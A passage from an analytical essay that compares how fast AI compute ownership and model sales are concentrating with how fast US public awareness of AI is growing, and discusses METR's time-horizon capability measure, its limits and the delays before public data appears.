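The hyperscalers' holdings grew about 23% a year relative to everyone else's, while the number of adults who had heard a lot about AI grew about 27% a year relative to the number who had not. On these figures, concentration did not grow faster than awareness.

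The gap between 0.21 and 0.24 is too small to mean much. Epoch AI rounds its shares to whole percentages, so the rate for ownership could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.23, and errors in the estimates could widen that range. The rate for awareness depends on when in 2022 Pew asked its question. If it asked in December, the interval was just over three years and the rate was about 0.30.

### Matching the dates and changing the series

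Pew's series also includes the months after ChatGPT's release, when AI was new to most people, while the ownership series starts more than a year later. Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys come closest to the dates of Epoch AI's ownership data. Between them, awareness rose from 40% to 48%, or 0.16 a year in log-odds if the surveys were two years apart. If Pew asked this question in August 2024, when it asked about chatbots, the rate was 0.22. Over matching dates, then, concentration grew either as fast as awareness or slightly faster.

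Other series give very different answers. The table applies the same formula to several of them.

| Series | Start | End | Change in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' share of AI compute | 63%, early 2024 | 71%, late 2025 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's share of operating compute | about 7%, end of 2024 | 11%, end of 2025 | about 0.45 |
| Top three labs' share of business spending on model APIs | 69%, 2023 | 95%, 2026 | about 0.7 |
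| US adults who have heard a lot about AI | 40%, 2024 | 48%, February 2026 | 0.16–0.22 |
| US adults who have heard a lot about chatbots | 28%, August 2024 | 44%, February 2026 | 0.47 |
| Companies agreeing to report to the Transparency Index | 74%, 2024 | 30%, 2025 | −1.9 |

OpenAI's share for 2024 is a rough figure that assumes operating compute tripled in 2025, as the total stock did. The spending shares come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Log-odds also magnify small errors near 100%. If the top three labs' true share in 2026 were 92% instead of 95%, the rate would fall to about 0.55, which would still be higher than the rate for either measure of awareness.

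The claim that concentration is growing faster than understanding is therefore much stronger for sales of model access than for chip ownership. Awareness of chatbots also rose quickly, but it is the measure least related to knowing who controls AI.

The last row measures companies' willingness to inform outsiders, which is different from awareness. This measure fell steeply, but it covers few companies, and the group changed between the two years.

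Awareness may also be levelling off. The one-point rise in Pew's latest survey is a rate of only about 0.06 a year. If the slowdown is not an effect of the new wording or sampling error, even compute ownership is now concentrating faster than awareness is spreading.

### Compute and capability

Quantities without a ceiling have grown far faster than any of these shares. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and OpenAI's quadrupled. The length of software task that AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of the evaluator METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That is roughly tenfold a year:

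2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

Five companies owned just under two-thirds of the world's AI compute in early 2024, and their share was roughly the same at the end of 2025. The amount they owned grew ninefold over that period, so someone relying on the early 2024 figures would still have been roughly right about the share but would have greatly underestimated the amount.

METR's measure, the time horizon, expresses an AI model's ability as a length of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has the same log-odds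 form as above:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × ln(h ÷ t)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of eight hours and β is 1, it would complete 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks.

The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be only a few minutes. The model also fails half the time on tasks at its horizon. In the same example, the longest tasks the model could complete with 80% success would take a person two hours.

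The trend has become steeper. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days for models since 2019, or roughly 3.6-fold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

### Why capability is getting harder to measure

A test cannot rank models that pass all of it. By January 2026, METR had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one. By then, METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

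In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within seven weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader, and Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model may not have improved on the previous leader's horizon. The 27 hours reported in November are close to Cotra's original forecast, though METR measured them on different tasks.

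The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope. But a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The analysis also could not rule out that the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, in which case the doubling time could be wrong as well.

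Equal proportional increases in task length can reflect unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so any claim about its pace depends on the scale used.

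Work inside companies also looks different from METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The extrapolated horizons come from a general capability index, not METR's own measurements, and four months is a short period for a trend. The comparison is still a good reason not to read "27 hours" as a description of ordinary office work.

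METR's new tests support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Labs can train a model on thousands of coding problems that software grades automatically, but nobody can quickly grade a choice of research direction. Models are also improving on tasks that software can't grade, but tests of these tasks depend on human judgement and take longer to grade.

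This makes it harder to say that the public is behind. People who want to understand what AI can do in late 2026 face a measure that its makers find increasingly hard to keep accurate. The evidence for rapid progress is strong, but specialists disagree about how to express its speed, so it would be unreasonable to judge the public's understanding by whether people know the latest horizon.

### How old the best public figures are

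Public understanding also depends on how quickly good information appears. Epoch AI published its estimates of the leading labs' compute for the end of 2025 on 9 September 2026. If the world's stock of compute kept tripling each year, it grew during the delay by a factor of:

3^(months of delay ÷ 12)

AI compute would have grown by a factor of 2.1 in the 8.3 months from 31 December to 9 September, or by 2.3 counting from the beginning of December. Either way, on the day the best public figures appeared, there was more than twice as much AI compute as they reported.

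The delay before publication mattered more for OpenAI than the uncertainty in the estimate. If OpenAI's compute continued to quadruple each year, it would have reached about 4.5 million H100 equivalents by the day of publication, twice the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for the end of 2025.

Epoch AI had already published similar but more tentative figures for OpenAI and Anthropic on 20 May. For anyone who read them, the delay was under five months, during which the stock would have grown about 1.5-fold.

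Figures for shares of compute go out of date much more slowly than figures for amounts. If the hyperscalers' share kept rising by 0.21 in log-odds a year, it went from 71% to about 74% in the 8.3 months to September and would be about 75% in early December 2026. The public figure for who owns the compute is therefore probably off by only a few percentage points, even though total compute has more than doubled.

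The UK's competition authority took 25 months after Microsoft's larger investment in OpenAI to decide that it had no jurisdiction. If the world's compute tripled every year, it would have grown almost tenfold in that time.

Company accounts appear faster, but they report dollar amounts rather than numbers of chips. Anthropic disclosed its third-quarter results on 2 November, 33 days after the quarter ended. In that time, the stock of AI compute grows by about 10%.

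Capability data can arrive even sooner, because outsiders can test a public model on the day it is released, although they have no access to models that labs use only internally. If horizons double every 3.6 months and a lab uses a model for 27 days before releasing it, the released model would, on trend, have a horizon about a sixth shorter than that of the lab's newest internal model.

More information is nevertheless public now. Epoch AI launched its public data on chip sales, chip owners and lab compute only in 2026. Before that, the public could not look up most of the figures used in this comparison.

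### Awareness, knowledge and expertise

The main weakness of the log-odds comparison is that it uses awareness as a measure of understanding. Pew Research Center asks people how much they have heard, and no pollster is known to have asked repeatedly who controls AI. Awareness overstates even people's familiarity with the products. Pew found that 44% of adults had heard a lot about chatbots, but only 18% were extremely or very confident in their ability to use them.

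Suppose a fifth of the adults who had heard a lot about AI in 2022, or about 5% of all adults, could name the largest owners of AI chips. If that fraction had stayed at a fifth as more people heard a lot about AI, the share of all adults who could name them would have reached almost 10% by 2026. Its log-odds would have risen by 0.17 a year, slightly more slowly than ownership concentrated. If the additional people had heard only about chatbots, the share would have stayed at 5%. Pew's data fit both cases, so they cannot show that public knowledge of who controls AI has kept up with concentration.

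The comparison also pairs a global measure of ownership with a measure of Americans' awareness. American voters matter more than most because their government has the most direct power over the leading labs. But the comparison doesn't measure awareness in India or Nigeria, where workers use AI more than Americans do and have almost no influence over the companies.

Perhaps the public does not need to keep up. Few people understand how regulators test aircraft engines, but passengers fly safely because specialists understand it. On this view, experts and officials need to know enough, and a survey of ordinary adults does not show whether they do.

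METR's study of Anthropic gives this view some support. Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence on how much AI speeds up the company's research, and METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on redacted evidence.

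Readers of that study have to trust METR's judgement, much as passengers trust an aviation inspector's. Unlike an inspector, who has legal authority and can ground an aircraft, METR depends on the company's permission. Even with access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put the redacted evidence together, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Experts can inform a legislature only if someone there wants to know the facts. In his introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland argues that law applies principles to facts, so a legislature that misunderstands the facts will choose the wrong principles or apply them badly. He recommends that lawmakers follow a technology early, before it becomes so connected to other systems that change is difficult. Public awareness can make an issue worth a politician's time, even when most voters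 do not know the details.

Attention may also be on the wrong part of the industry, as Akimitsu argues, pointing upstream to chip packaging and lithography. Measuring the pace of change cannot settle this, because a test based only on rising shares would miss lithography, the most concentrated stage of the supply chain. ASML already makes all the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, so its share cannot rise, and the log-odds of a 100% share are infinite.

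These stages are also the easiest for the public to learn about, because the facts change slowly. An accurate 2024 article on who makes lithography machines is still correct, but one on which lab leads the business market is badly out of date. If people know little about ASML or TSMC, the speed of AI doesn't explain it well.
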